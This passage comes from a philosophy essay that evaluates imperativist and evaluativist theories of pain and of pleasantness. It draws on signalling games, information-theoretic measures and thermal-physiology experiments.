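Using the share of uncertainty avoids the proof, but the result then depends on how finely one divides states and acts. Suppose the animal in Game A has four equally likely ways of protecting its leg and four of carrying on, depending on the ground under it. There are now eight acts, so the signal removes only a third of the uncertainty about the act. This is the same share as for the state, so the signal no longer counts as a command, even though the sensor hasn't changed.

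Counting two states as different only if they call for different acts would not fix this. The four harmful conditions in Game A all call for protection, so they would merge into one state, and the harmless conditions would merge into another. Game A would then become Lewis's original game, where the signal is neutral. Klein instead asks whether the causes of a signal form a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature and isn't just convenient for us. Burns, cuts, sprains and frostbite may not form one, but an opponent could say that they are all injuries, and that injury is a natural enough kind for a signal to report.

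Another complication is that a signal can be related to the world in more than one way. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a sensory system that can't distinguish nutritious flies from harmless flying specks, and so sends the same signal for both. The signal carries the information "fly or speck" if we go by what causes it, but its content is "fly" if we go by when acting on it succeeds. The same choice arises in Game A. Its signal has four different causes, but acting on it succeeds whenever the leg needs protection, so a descriptive theorist could say that the signal reports only that the leg needs protection.

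Planer and Godfrey-Smith don't think we have to choose one of these relations as the signal's real meaning. They agree with Lewis that once we know what rules the sender and receiver follow, what the rules achieve and why they exist, nothing about the signal's meaning is left to explain. If that is right, "This leg needs protection" and "Protect this leg!" may be equally good translations of the signal in Game A. An imperativist who prefers the second would then have to point to a further difference in how the animal produces or uses the signal.

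## Martínez and Klein's model of pain as a signal inside the body

Most work on signalling games concerns communication between organisms, such as the sexton and Revere or a troop of vervet monkeys. In *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, Martínez and Klein argue that these games should apply equally well within an organism, and they use one to support the claim that the content of pain is mostly a command. In the simplest version, one part of the body responds to the condition of an ankle by producing pain, which is the signal, and another part acts on it.

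As they have since summarised it, their argument needs three claims:

- The conditions that cause pain are very diverse.
- The same response suits all of them, which is to protect the part that hurts.
- A signal is a command if its causes are diverse but call for the same response.

The third claim is a test for commands, and its result can depend on how finely one divides causes and responses. The other two claims are about bodies and behaviour, so evidence can support or undermine them.

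The conclusion that pain signals are "predominantly" imperative is weaker than the view in Klein's book, where pain has no descriptive content at all. An ache in the ankle makes it more likely that something is wrong with the ankle than with the wrist, so it carries some information about the body. Martínez can easily accept this, because his 2011 theory already treated a pain's location and quality as descriptive. Klein needs a further argument, such as his claim that the command presupposes an ankle without describing it.

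Martínez and Barlassina later stated the idea more sharply as the "Informational Asymmetry Principle", which they credit to the 2016 paper and Zollman. On this principle, a mental state that is more informative about behaviour than about the world has imperative content and no indicative content. It has both only if it is equally informative about the two. They offer the principle as fallible evidence about content, not as a definition. Taken literally, it implies that a tiny difference in information could remove all of a pain's descriptive content, which is hard to believe. The graded claim of the 2016 paper seems safer for pain.

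### How closely pain follows injury

Klein's examples of what causes pain fall into four groups: acute injury, threatened injury, exertion and healing. Exertion and healing are the hardest to reconcile with the view that pain reports damage. Muscles can ache during an ordinary run that does them no harm, and an injured ankle aches while it heals.

Klein and Martínez add that the intensity of a pain tracks the severity of an injury "only very roughly". Pain from one injury can rise and fall over a day as the person rests or takes painkillers, or for no obvious reason, and the person concludes that the pain has changed, not the injury. Coninx agrees, though she rejects imperativism. She credits the theory with not requiring pain to indicate any one type of bodily state, because very different conditions produce pain and the pain system often fails to register damage.

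Melzack, Wall and Ty (1982), in *Acute pain in an emergency clinic*, measured one kind of failure, in which pain doesn't immediately follow injury. They excluded patients who had life-threatening injuries or who were agitated, drunk or in shock. Of the remaining 138 patients, 51 (37 per cent) said that they had felt no pain at the time of injury. For most of these the pain began within an hour, but for some it took nine hours or more. Fifty-three per cent of the 46 patients with injuries only to the skin, such as cuts and burns, had a pain-free period, compared with 28 per cent of the 86 with deeper injuries, such as fractures and sprains. The patients were mostly embarrassed at seeming careless or worried about losing wages, and none expected to gain from the injury, so relief can't explain the delays.

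The study shows that injury often occurs without pain, at least for a while. This differs from Martínez and Klein's first claim, which is that pain has many different causes. If a smoke detector missed a third of all fires but never went off without one, anyone who heard it could still be sure that there was a fire. Everyone in the clinic had an injury, so the study can't show how often people are in pain without one. Headaches, hard exercise and phantom limbs are better evidence that pain occurs without injury.

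The clinic's figures do help Martínez and Klein in another way. If a sender follows a fixed rule, its signal can't carry more information about the act than about the state, which is a problem for anyone who identifies commands by comparing the two amounts. But some patients with skin injuries felt pain at once and others didn't, so the type of injury alone doesn't determine whether there is a signal. If "the state" means the injury, pain could therefore carry more information about behaviour than about the state. Whether it does depends on how closely protection follows pain, and people also protect injuries that don't hurt yet, as when a man who has just cut off the end of his finger holds his hand carefully because he can see the injury.

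Klein, following Wall, thinks painless injury is an adaptation for emergencies. In the discussion under his blog post, he added that this probably requires no complex assessment of the situation, because painless injury occurs in many types of emergency and in animals. The clinic's results don't fit this explanation very well. If pain shuts down so that people can get help, one might expect this to happen most often after the worse injuries, but cuts and burns were more often painless at first than fractures and sprains. This suggests that some delays in pain depend on which tissue is injured and have little to do with danger. The results don't refute Klein, though, because the study left out the most severe injuries, where his explanation is most plausible.

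### Whether "threat" unifies the causes

A descriptive theorist can accept that burns, sprains and overworked muscles are physically different and still claim that they have something in common. "Threat" describes this common feature better than the usual term, "disturbance", because it covers a hand that is close to a fire but not yet disturbed, a back that may give way on the next lift, and a half-healed ankle that may tear again.

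Writing about valence in general, Martínez and Barlassina argue that a theory shouldn't say that a mental state represents a list of unrelated alternatives, because cognition extracts unity from varied data. They cite the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who describes cognition as representing unitary objects. Applied to pain, their argument counts against the content "Your ankle is sprained, or broken, or tired, or about to give way", but not obviously against "Your ankle is under threat", which isn't a list. The word "poison" similarly describes arsenic, cyanide and snake venom, though they have little in common chemically.

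Martínez and Klein could answer that poisons are alike only in what they do to people, and that threats to an ankle are alike only in that the ankle needs protection. Klein makes the same point about itch and the need to scratch. "Threat" would then be another way of referring to the response. But an untreatable tumour is still a threat because it endangers the patient, even though no response would protect her. Cutter and Tye's definition of badness as aptness to harm also concerns what a condition is likely to do to the body, not what the person should do about it.

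Imperativists use these words too. Martínez says pain is about dealing with bodily threats, and in his early formula pain is a command to stop a bodily disturbance. If the causes of pain are too diverse for an experience to represent them as a disturbance, it is unclear how a command could specify which disturbance to stop. His wording in the joint paper on intensity, "See to it that this bodily state does not exist!", may avoid the problem, because "this" can refer to a condition without classifying it. Klein's formula mentions only a body part, a type of action and a priority, so it needs no word for the cause.

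### Whether one response suits every pain

Coninx's main objection is to the second claim, that all these conditions call for protection. Coninx argues that there is no type of action for which a command to perform it is either sufficient or necessary for pain. A state can issue such a command without being a pain, and a pain can occur without issuing it.

She argues against sufficiency by comparing sunburn with disgust. A person with sunburned arms avoids letting anything touch them. Someone with bare arms in a filthy station toilet does the same out of disgust, which protects her skin from infection. Both states motivate the same action and protect the same part of the body, but only the first is a pain.

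This is a problem for Klein's theory of what makes a state a pain, but not for the claim that pain signals are mostly imperative. Disgust and the pain of sunburn could both be commands not to touch anything, even though only one of them is a pain.

Coninx's argument against necessity matters more here, because it concerns how varied the responses to pain are. Some of the examples in this table are Klein's, and the others are ones that Coninx gives or cites:

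| Painful condition | What people do |
|---|---|
| Hand near a flame | Pull it back |
| Sunburn | Keep things from touching the skin |
| Broken ankle | Keep weight off it |
| Bumped knee | Groan and rub it |
| Bowel cramps | Curl up, or massage or warm the belly |
| Migraine | Keep still and avoid light and noise |
| Cluster headache | Move about restlessly |

People also respond to a single pain in several ways. Someone who burns her hand on a hotplate pulls it away, screams and looks for cold water. A baby with cramps screams and rolls around, which brings an adult who can help.

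The responses in the table are about as varied as the conditions that cause pain. If we can group the responses together as ways of protecting the body, we can also group the conditions together as threats to it. The conditions look more varied only if we describe them in detail and the responses in general terms. Martínez and Klein would need a reason for describing the two at different levels of detail.

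A broader command doesn't help much. Coninx considers Martínez's command to see to it that a bodily disturbance doesn't exist, which someone could obey by putting cream on a sunburn, taking a painkiller or seeing a doctor. She objects that these actions are too many and too sophisticated for a pain to prompt without further thought. She also considers an evolutionary defence of the narrower command, which says that gut cramps inherited their command to rest from limb cramps and acquired other uses later. She finds no evidence for this, and some studies suggest that the muscles of the inner organs and those that move the limbs evolved separately.

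Martínez and Klein could give a better reply by considering one type of pain at a time. Migraine and sunburn feel different and occur in different places, so we can treat them as two signals, and there is no reason why they should require the same response. Each signal need only have more varied causes than responses. An aching ankle may be sprained, broken, overused or half healed, and in each case the person should keep weight off it. In Klein's example of a sore back in the gym, he should likewise put the bar down whether he is tired or injured.

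But back pain is also a problem for this reply. Rest often helps to make pain chronic, as the physical therapist said on Klein's blog, and Coninx notes that losing mobility plays a large part in how pain becomes chronic, and regaining it a large part in treatment. So someone whose lower back starts to ache halfway through a set of deadlifts may do best to stop, while someone who has had the ache for a year may do best to exercise. If both the causes and the best responses vary, Klein's test doesn't classify the ache as either a command or a report.

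Klein replied that he had concentrated on the immediate effects of pain. This makes sense if the test concerns what pain gets people to do, because most people ease off when their back starts to hurt. But Klein's own version of the test concerns the *best* response, which for chronic back pain may be the opposite of what people do. He could say that the best response is the one that served our ancestors, and that chronic pain is a misfire. Coninx's objection that headaches are too common to be misfires would then apply to chronic back pain as well, unless modern life has made it much more common than it used to be.

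### Who sends the signal and who receives it

Even if both claims about pain were true, the argument would still need a sender and a receiver inside the body. The sexton and Revere are two separate people, and the lanterns just hang between them. Planer and Godfrey-Smith warn that parts of an organism often don't divide up so clearly. Any chain of causes has earlier and later stages, but coming before or after the signal isn't enough to make a stage part of the sender or receiver. Hormones are quite like external signals in how the body makes and uses them. Neurons are less like them, because they filter and combine activity and create new patterns as well as carrying it from one place to another.

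Planer and Godfrey-Smith conclude that fitting the sender-receiver model is a matter of degree. They also think people are too quick to see signals, and so tend to describe partial cases in terms that fit only the clear ones.

If the felt ache in an ankle is the signal, its sender must come after the nervous system has strengthened, weakened or blocked the input from the ankle. The ankle's nociceptive neurons come too early to be the sender, because their activity isn't pain and can continue without pain under an anaesthetic. The gate control theory of pain, which Melzack and Wall proposed in 1965, was an early account of how the nervous system changes this input.

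The choice of sender affects what counts as the state. A nociceptive neuron responds to nearby conditions such as heat or pressure, while a sender in the brain could also respond to whether the animal is still in danger. If the neuron is the sender and an animal feels no pain from a wound while escaping, the signal failed to get through. If the sender is in the brain, sending no pain signal may be the correct response to the state "wounded but not yet safe". A descriptive theorist could use this to argue that pain tracks its causes better than it seems to, if those causes include the animal's situation as well as its injuries. This wouldn't explain the clinic's patients, though, unless they were in some danger when they cut themselves.

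Klein and Martínez suggest that the signal's receivers likely include some regions of the motor cortex, which controls movement. But Klein also argues that pain is conscious so that an animal can plan around it, and planning requires more than the motor cortex. He also compares a person to a citizen who accepts the authority of the state, and this comparison requires the receiver to be the person herself.

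Whose uncertainty we measure makes a difference to the argument. Martínez and Barlassina say we should measure the uncertainty of whatever mechanism uses the mental state, given the other information it has. They accept that finding out what other information it has is a substantial empirical task. A region of motor cortex that received only the pain might be unable to distinguish a sprain from a fracture or a cramp. A woman who felt her foot slip off the kerb already has a good idea of the cause, so the ache reduces her uncertainty about it only a little. The pain may therefore carry different amounts of information for the motor cortex and for her.

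Pain fits the model well in one respect. Planer and Godfrey-Smith call a set of signals "organised" if receivers use a relation between the signals. In a simple alarm system, for example, animals might call more loudly when predators are closer, and listeners might respond to the loudness. Pains seem to be organised too, because people with two injuries usually deal first with the one that hurts more. If the intensity of pain correlates only very roughly with the severity of injuries but predicts well which one a person will tend first, that would be the kind of asymmetry Martínez and Klein need. Researchers could test this without first deciding whether burns and sprains belong to one kind. An evaluativist would probably answer that the person tends the more painful injury first because the pain represents a worse condition, but would then have to accept that such representations are often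 inaccurate.

Lewis's model also assumes that the sender and receiver have mostly the same interests. This is a safe assumption for two parts of one animal's nervous system, since neither can leave descendants unless the animal does. Planer and Godfrey-Smith note that the parts of an organism have no beliefs or desires that could conflict. A person's beliefs and desires at one time, however, can conflict with those at a later time, which is why people sometimes restrict their own future choices.

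If the receiver is the whole person, the sender and receiver may not share the same interests. The therapist on Klein's blog mentioned boxers who said they felt no pain during a fight, and suggested that this lasts as long as they believe they can win. A boxer who does feel pain in his broken hand may want to keep punching with it, even though he will want a working hand next month. Klein and Martínez say the function of the pain system is to keep people healthy, so in this case it serves his later interest in a working hand over his present wish to keep fighting.

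A signal can still be useful despite some conflict of this kind. In the computer search of three-state games that Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) found a few games in which informative signals survived even though the players ranked the acts in opposite orders in every state. But Planer and Godfrey-Smith also describe a rival approach from biology, due to Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, on which a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's manipulates the receiver rather than informing it, often with signals that are hard to ignore. Pain sounds a good deal like such a signal, which would make the ache in the boxer's hand less like an order he could understand and refuse, and more like a shove.

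## Whether unpleasantness tells more about the world or about behaviour

Martínez and Barlassina extend Martínez and Klein's argument from pain to everything that feels pleasant or unpleasant, from the taste of Marmite to the smell of rotten fish. They argue against Carruthers, who holds that such feelings represent things as good or bad for the animal. They reply to parts of his paper *On Valence*, which they had seen before it came out in July 2023. The University of Sheffield's repository dates their article to 2026 but has held it since June 2023.

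### Two tests for a command

Martínez and Barlassina's first test, the Informational Asymmetry Principle, compares how much information a mental state carries about the world with how much it carries about behaviour. For example, an instruction in someone's motor system to move her right hand predicts the movement but carries little information about her surroundings, so it counts as a command. They count only the world as it affects her senses, not as her actions will change it. Otherwise, an order to close a door would carry information about the door whenever someone obeyed it.

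According to Martínez and Barlassina's Processing Stage Principle, a state closer to the senses is probably a report, one closer to behaviour is probably a command, and one in between is probably both. The idea is that the mind first works out what there is and then what to do about it. Abstract beliefs are far from the senses but aren't commands, so distance from the senses isn't enough to make a state a command. But many abstract beliefs are also far from any particular act, and Martínez and Barlassina don't say how to compare the two distances.

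Both principles are only fallible guides, so a single odd case wouldn't refute them. But an evaluativist could also accept both and argue that pleasantness is an exception. Martínez and Barlassina would then want to know how else evaluative states get their content.

Carruthers accepts that evaluative content is a kind of indicative content. So if pleasant and unpleasant states carry far more information about behaviour than about the world, and occur late in processing, they probably have no indicative content and therefore no evaluative content. Carruthers can agree that pleasantness predicts behaviour, since someone who enjoys Marmite usually takes another bite, but he has to reject the claim that pleasantness carries little information about the world. The main evidence offered for that claim is an experiment on temperature.

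### Mower's experiment on thermal pleasantness

A cool breeze is pleasant to an overheated person and unpleasant to a chilled one. Physiologists use Cabanac's term "alliesthesia" for the way the body's internal state can change whether a stimulus is pleasant. In 1976, Mower published an experiment on how people judge warm and cold stimuli at different body temperatures.

Martínez and Barlassina describe the participants' bodies as either colder or hotter than normal, and the external temperature as low, medium or high. The graph they redraw has three lines for body temperature, so Mower presumably also tested people at a normal temperature. Cold participants found heat pleasant and cold unpleasant, while overheated participants found the reverse. Both high and low pleasantness ratings therefore occurred at each extreme of external temperature and of body temperature. Martínez and Barlassina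 conclude that pleasantness carries almost no information about either temperature.

Mower also asked how intense the stimuli felt. Ouzzahra, Havenith and Redortier report in *Regional distribution of thermal sensitivity to cold* that passively warming or cooling the body didn't affect this. So a cold stimulus could change from unpleasant to pleasant while feeling just as cold. This fits Martínez and Barlassina's view well, because it suggests that felt coldness represents the stimulus and pleasantness has a different function.

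How cold something feels does depend partly on the state of the body, though. Ouzzahra and colleagues pressed a probe at 20°C against 16 places on the upper bodies of 14 men, both at rest and while they cycled gently. Cycling raised the men's core temperature by about half a degree, and they rated the probe 1.2 points less cold than at rest on a scale from 0 to 10. This doesn't contradict Mower, because exercise changes much besides core temperature. But it suggests that the senses also combine information about a stimulus with information about the body, and nobody takes this to show that coldness is a command.

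### Four combinations of temperature

In a simplified case, whether unpleasantness carries more information about the world or about behaviour depends on what "the world" includes. Suppose the weather is equally likely to be hot or cold, and a woman's body is also equally likely to be hot or cold, independently of the weather. She finds being outside pleasant only when the two temperatures differ. She stays out if it is pleasant and goes in if it isn't.

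| Outside | Body | Feeling | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Hot | Unpleasant | Go in |
| Hot | Cold | Pleasant | Stay out |
| Cold | Hot | Pleasant | Stay out |
| Cold | Cold | Unpleasant | Go in |

Someone who learns only whether she finds it pleasant gets the following information:

- **0 bits about the outside temperature.** It is hot in one of the two pleasant cases and cold in the other, so the chance that it is hot remains a half.
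- **0 bits about her body temperature**, for the same reason.
- **1 bit about the pair of temperatures.** There are four equally likely pairs, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and her feeling narrows them to two, which leaves 1 bit.
- **1 bit about her act.** Without her feeling, staying out and going in are equally likely, and with it there is no doubt.

If "the world" means either temperature alone, her feeling counts as a command. If it means both temperatures together, her feeling is equally informative about the world and about behaviour, so by Martínez and Barlassina's principle it is both a report and a command. On this second reading, her feeling can't be more informative about behaviour than about the world, because a signal that follows a fixed rule never carries more bits about an act than about the full state that produces it.

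If she sometimes acts against her feelings, they carry less information about her act than about the temperatures. Suppose that one time in ten, at random, she stays out when it is unpleasant or goes in when it is pleasant. Her feeling still carries 1 bit about the pair of temperatures, but only about 0.53 bits about her act, because the remaining uncertainty about the act is the entropy of a one-in-ten event, about 0.47 bits. People do act against their feelings, and Martínez and Barlassina themselves mention a marathon runner who keeps going when every step is unpleasant.

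They could compare shares of uncertainty instead of bits. When she always follows her feeling, it removes all the uncertainty about her act and only half the uncertainty about the pair. But the shares differ because "stay out" covers both warming up in the sun and cooling off in the wind, and "go in" covers both escaping the heat and escaping the cold. If we count these as four acts, her feeling removes half the uncertainty about them too.

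Their view that we should measure the uncertainty of the mechanism that uses the feeling creates a further problem. Suppose this mechanism already has the information that her body is cold. Her feeling of pleasure then implies that it is hot outside, so it carries a full bit about the outside temperature rather than 0. We can't tell from Mower's ratings whether the mechanisms that use thermal pleasure have separate access to body temperature.

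### Whether the pair is one property

Martínez and Barlassina expect evaluativists to say that pleasantness represents the combination of temperatures as good. They object that this combination is a disjunction of two cases, a cold body in hot surroundings or a hot body in cold surroundings. Philosophers of science such as Putnam and Fodor have argued that disconnected cases make a poor scientific category. By contrast, "More of this!" seems as unified as a content could be.

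However, whether a property looks disjunctive depends on how we describe it. A child nearby and an adult further away can cast images of the same height on the retina, so the visual system has to combine image height with distance to get each person's size. In terms of those two variables, "about two metres tall" is a long list: a large image and a short distance, or a smaller image and a longer distance, and so on. We still accept that people can see how tall someone is. The list has a simple principle behind it, since every combination comes from things of the same size.

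Thermal physiology suggests a similar principle for pleasantness. The body regulates its core temperature around a set point, normally about 37°C, and a stimulus tends to be pleasant if it brings the core closer to that point. *The Response of Human Thermal Sensation and Its Prediction to Temperature Step-Change* illustrates this with fever. A person whose core is at 37.5°C and whose set point is 37°C will normally find a warm stimulus unpleasant. If a fever raises her set point to 38°C, she will find it pleasant at the same core temperature. Warming a cold body and cooling a hot one both reduce the measurable gap between core temperature and set point, so an evaluativist needn't treat the two cases as unrelated.

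Martínez and Barlassina could reply that a set point is a target. The two cases would then be alike only in relation to the body's target, as one would expect of a command. This reply has some force, but a report can also be about a target. A satnav message that the car is getting closer to Leeds is true or false, even though the driver chose Leeds as the destination.

A more serious difficulty for evaluativists is that the gap doesn't account for all thermal pleasure. *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception* cites studies in which warming or cooling part of the body was pleasant or unpleasant although core temperature hadn't changed. Evaluativists could say that skin temperature helps predict changes in core temperature, so the pleasure represents where the body's temperature is heading. But even skin and core temperature together may not determine how someone feels. In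 one experiment in *Hypoxia gradually augments metabolic and thermoperceptual responsiveness to repeated whole‐body cold stress*, people repeatedly sat in water at 20°C. During the first half hour of the later immersions, they reported more discomfort than in the first immersion, although their skin and rectal temperatures were similar. The researchers thought that the earlier immersions had probably put them in a worse mood.

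That result doesn't show that discomfort isn't descriptive, even though it looks like a loss of information about the world. The participants also said that the water felt colder, so a bad mood seems to distort the sense of coldness too, and everyone agrees that this sense is descriptive.

The charge of disjunctiveness isn't convincing for temperature. It is stronger against Carruthers's general theory, because he thinks warmth, food, sex and other people's admiration all seem good in the same sense, yet they share no physical quantity like a temperature difference. He has to say that they are united by their value for biological fitness, and Mower's experiment didn't measure whether the pleasant stimuli were good for anyone.

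### Two readings of choice and learning

Martínez and Barlassina also apply their principles to the models of choice that Carruthers relies on, in which a person picks whichever imagined option feels best. Their example is someone choosing between an apple and a glass of water:

| | Hungry, not thirsty | Thirsty, not hungry |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the apple | +5 | −1 |
| Pick the water | +1 | +10 |

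They say that pleasantness in such a model carries perfect information about the choice, apart from some noise, but little about the world, because it combines what is on offer with the state of the body. In this table, however, it also carries perfect information about the state of the body. If imagining the apple gives +5, she is hungry and will pick the apple, and if it gives −1, she is thirsty and will pick the water. If the two states are equally likely, pleasantness carries 1 bit about her bodily state and 1 bit about her choice.

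Martínez and Barlassina call the table a massive simplification. The pleasure also depends on factors such as how averse a woman is to risk and how heavily she discounts future rewards. She might choose an apple because it looks delicious, because she expects to be hungry later, or because the water looks even worse. We then learn little about the apple from her choice. But these factors also weaken the link between pleasantness and behaviour. We can't predict that she will choose an apple that gives +5 without knowing what the water gives, because she would choose water that gives +10 instead.

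The models are equally neutral about learning. Suppose that Pablo sees a carambola, a tropical fruit, and expects to enjoy it a lot. He takes a bite and finds it dull, so he is less keen the next time. A standard way to model this is to move the stored number part of the way towards the new one:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (experienced pleasantness − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If Pablo expected 8, experienced 2 and has a learning rate of 0.5, his new estimate is 5. The equation is the same whichever theory is true, and the theories differ over what the numbers measure:

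| | Evaluativist reading | Imperativist reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before the bite | The fruit seems very good | Pablo expects a strong "More of this!" |
| During the bite | It seems only slightly good | He gets a weak "More of this!" |
| Afterwards | He stores a lower value for the fruit | He stores a weaker command |
| Next time | He picks what seems best | He picks what has the strongest command |

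Carruthers accepts that the imperativist reading is consistent with the science but considers it unnecessary. The imperativist column does have an extra complication, because before the bite Pablo has both a command to eat and an expectation of how strong a command he will get. That expectation can be mistaken, as his was. Imperativists can admit this without making pleasure itself descriptive, since a soldier can wrongly predict an order that is neither true nor false. But they must then posit both a command and a description of it.

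The learning model that Martínez and Barlassina discuss in most detail comes from the neuroscientists Juechems and Summerfield (2019). In their model, an agent has goals, which Martínez and Barlassina write as Θ\*, and is currently at some distance from them, in a state Θ. Each action would take it to a new state, Θ′. An action is pleasant if it brings the agent closer to its goals and unpleasant if it takes the agent further away, and the agent stores these results for later choices. For a single goal, we could write this as:

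pleasantness = |Θ − Θ\*| − |Θ′ − Θ\*|

Suppose the goal is a body temperature of 37°C. A warm bath that raises someone's temperature from 36°C to 36.5°C brings it half a degree closer to the goal, so the bath scores +0.5. A cool bath that lowers it from 38°C to 37.5°C also scores +0.5, while a warm bath that raises it from 38°C to 38.5°C scores −0.5.

Martínez and Barlassina read this as a model of commands, because anyone who has the scores can work out what the agent will tend to do next. They also argue that pleasantness can't represent a property of the fruit or the bath, because the scores depend on many internal factors. This counts against evaluativists who think that pleasure represents the bath as good in itself, but not against Carruthers, who means good for the animal. Martínez and Barlassina quote Juechems and Summerfield's description of value as "a summary of whether the agent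 is approaching or retreating from its goals". Such a summary can be accurate or inaccurate, so this description fits a report at least as well as a command.

The model fits less well with Carruthers's claim that pleasure represents *adaptive* value. In the model, a stamp collector enjoys completing a set because she has reached her goal, whether or not the goal improves her fitness. Carruthers suggests treating goals as learned rewards, which have become valuable by association with what natural selection has made us like. That may work for money or praise, but for stamps the evaluativist would do better to say that pleasure represents progress towards a goal, and drop the reference to fitness.

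### Whether the command is surplus

Carruthers concludes from his account of content that pleasantness is at least a report about value. He argues that this report alone can explain how animals choose and learn, so we have no reason to think pleasantness also contains a command. He also points out that unpleasant feelings lead people to judge that something is bad, as when someone sees a grizzly coming and says, "Oh, this is bad!"

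The judgement is weak evidence, because orders lead to such judgements too. If a firefighter tells people to leave a building, they will conclude that something is wrong there. The argument from simplicity is better, but it works only against people who think that pleasantness has both kinds of content, and Martínez and Barlassina think it has only one. They don't directly address the charge that commands are redundant, but the rest of their argument implies a reply. If pleasantness carries little information about value, there is no report to make the command redundant.

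They add that a report would not motivate anyone by itself. On their view, the pleasure of drinking coffee is a command to have more, so it needs nothing else to motivate the drinker. If the pleasure only represented the coffee as good, the drinker would also need something like a desire for what is good. Carruthers answers that pleasantness motivates indirectly, by affecting decisions, which produce the intentions that cause action. On his account, the decision-making system must therefore be set up to choose what seems best, while on the imperativist account it must be set up to carry out the strongest command. Neither arrangement is obviously simpler.

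The two sides also disagree about which relation between a signal and the world matters. Carruthers follows Shea in asking which information explains a signal's role. Martínez and Barlassina also cite Shea, but they assume that any difference in explanation depends on a prior difference in the amount of information. They say they can "safely gloss over" the distinction, but that seems less safe here. Natural selection might have kept pleasure because it roughly indicates what is good for an animal, even if it predicts much more accurately what the animal will do. An animal gains nothing from a signal that perfectly predicts its behaviour if that behaviour doesn't suit its situation.

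### Where the brain processes pleasantness

Carruthers's second argument against imperativism is about the brain. If pleasantness and unpleasantness were instructions to do something to get more or less of an experience, he thinks they should involve the more abstract parts of premotor cortex, which prepares movements. If they were more like active goals, they should involve dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to keep goals in mind. But researchers find pleasantness mainly in networks that link the ventral striatum with orbitofrontal cortex, and unpleasantness mostly in networks that link the amygdala and anterior insula with other parts of orbitofrontal cortex. According to Carruthers, most neuroscientists think that orbitofrontal cortex codes for the value of outcomes, and it would take very strong philosophical arguments to overturn that consensus.

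Martínez and Barlassina reply that "Less of this!" tells a person what to do but not how, so it isn't a plan or an instruction to move in a particular way. Nor is it an intention, since a marathon runner's discomfort commands her to have less of it while she still intends to finish. So imperativists needn't expect to find valence in motor cortex or in the regions that maintain goals.

Martínez and Barlassina also deny that neuroscientists' talk of "value" supports evaluativism. In decision theory, an option's value measures how strongly someone prefers it, and philosophers disagree about whether preferring something involves representing it as good. The neuroscientists they quote often connect value with guiding choice. Farnsworth and Elwood, for example, write that an experience feels bad because it is far from the state an animal seeks and because it motivates a response. Martínez and Barlassina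 take this as support for imperativism, although the part about distance from a desired state sounds more like a report than a command.

The reply succeeds against Carruthers's prediction about motor areas, because a command doesn't have to be located in the system that carries it out. But it leaves imperativists without a prediction about where in the brain to look. It also makes the Processing Stage Principle harder to apply. According to Carruthers's summary of the research, neighbouring regions combine pleasantness with the likelihood of an outcome and the effort required, and further regions then resolve the competition between options before anyone decides to act. Pleasantness therefore comes well after the senses but several steps before behaviour, and the principle treats a state in the middle as both a report and a command.

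Experiments on temperature confirm that the brain processes pleasantness separately from sensation. Rolls, Grabenhorst and Parris (2008), in *Warm pleasant feelings in the brain*, found that activity in somatosensory cortex and part of the insula correlated with the perceived intensity of warm and cold stimuli but not with their pleasantness. This fits both theories, since neither equates pleasantness with intensity. Farrell, Johnson and colleagues, in *Brain activation associated with ratings of the hedonic component*, warmed and cooled people's whole bodies and found that thermal pleasantness was widely distributed in the brain. This is a reason to be careful about any argument that relies on pleasantness having a single location.

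### Why people look at horrible things

Carruthers's argument about attention targets reflexive imperativism, the view that an unpleasant experience has the content "Less of me!" People often can't help looking at a gruesome accident, even though seeing it is very unpleasant. If the experience had that content, they should look away automatically or never notice the accident in the first place. Evaluativists can say that representing something as bad attracts attention to it, because bad things matter to an animal as much as good ones do.

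Pleasant experiences don't cause the same difficulty. Suppose someone proofreading a dull article sees the word "island" and finds herself remembering a holiday in the Caribbean. A reflexive imperativist can say that the memory's content was a command for more of itself, which she obeyed by attending to the memory.

Martínez and Barlassina answer the argument about brain regions in detail but don't address this one. One possible reply is that a person has to attend to a command before she can obey it. A baby's cry makes its parents want less crying, and they have to attend to the crying to reduce it. This could explain why people first notice the accident, but not why they keep staring at it. To explain the staring, a reflexive imperativist would need a competing motive, such as curiosity, that outweighs the command to look away. This is plausible, since some people do cover their eyes, and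 others later say they wish they hadn't looked. Evaluativists, in turn, need to explain why a phobia of spiders makes people spend less time looking at pictures of them.

First-order imperativists can more easily explain why people look closely at an accident, because on their view the command is about the accident and not about seeing it. The command "Make sure this doesn't happen to you!" gives people a good reason to look.

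### What an experiment could settle

An experiment could test Martínez and Barlassina's claim about information using categories defined before the results are in. Researchers could dress participants in a suit that warms or cools the skin and keep them slightly too hot or too cold. "The world" would mean how much each change in the suit's temperature closes the gap between the participant's core temperature and the set point, and "behaviour" would mean whether the participant presses a button to keep the change or to cancel it.

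On some trials, the researchers would also pay participants to keep an unpleasant change or cancel a pleasant one. Payment alters what people do but not how much the change helps the body. If ratings of pleasantness still tracked the benefit but no longer predicted the choice, they would carry more information about the world than about behaviour, at least in that setting. Martínez and Barlassina could fairly object that the money had only outweighed the command. To allow for this, the researchers could record the smallest payment that changes each choice. If two changes in temperature helped the body equally, but participants needed more money to give up the more pleasant one, pleasantness would carry information about motivation that it doesn't carry about the benefit. Carruthers would have to treat such differences as errors in how the body represents value, which would become less plausible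 the more of them there were.

This would test how much information pleasantness carries, but not whether the amount of information determines its content. The accident scene suggests a more direct test of "Less of me!" Researchers could show people equally unpleasant pictures and vary whether a closer look is useful, for example by including clues about how to avoid an electric shock in some of them. If greater unpleasantness made people look longer when looking was useful and look away sooner when it wasn't, it would work the way Klein says a report does, where the best response depends on the circumstances. If it always made them look away sooner, and curiosity explained any longer looking, reflexive imperativists would have an answer to Carruthers.

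## Whether a command explains why pain moves us and gives us reasons

Imperativists often recommend their theory by saying that it explains why pain gets people to act. Suppose a woman steps into a bath that is too hot and lifts her foot out again. In *What Makes Pains Unpleasant?*, Bain separates several facts about her pain that a theory has to account for:

- It moves her to lift her foot.
- It makes lifting her foot reasonable, so that anyone who knows about the pain can see the point of what she did. A reflex has no point of this kind.
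- It is bad for her to undergo, apart from anything it leads to.

A theory could explain why pain makes someone pull her foot out of the water without explaining why it gives her a reason to do so. An electric shock to her leg muscles might also get her foot out, but it wouldn't give her a reason to take it out.

### Motivation without a further desire

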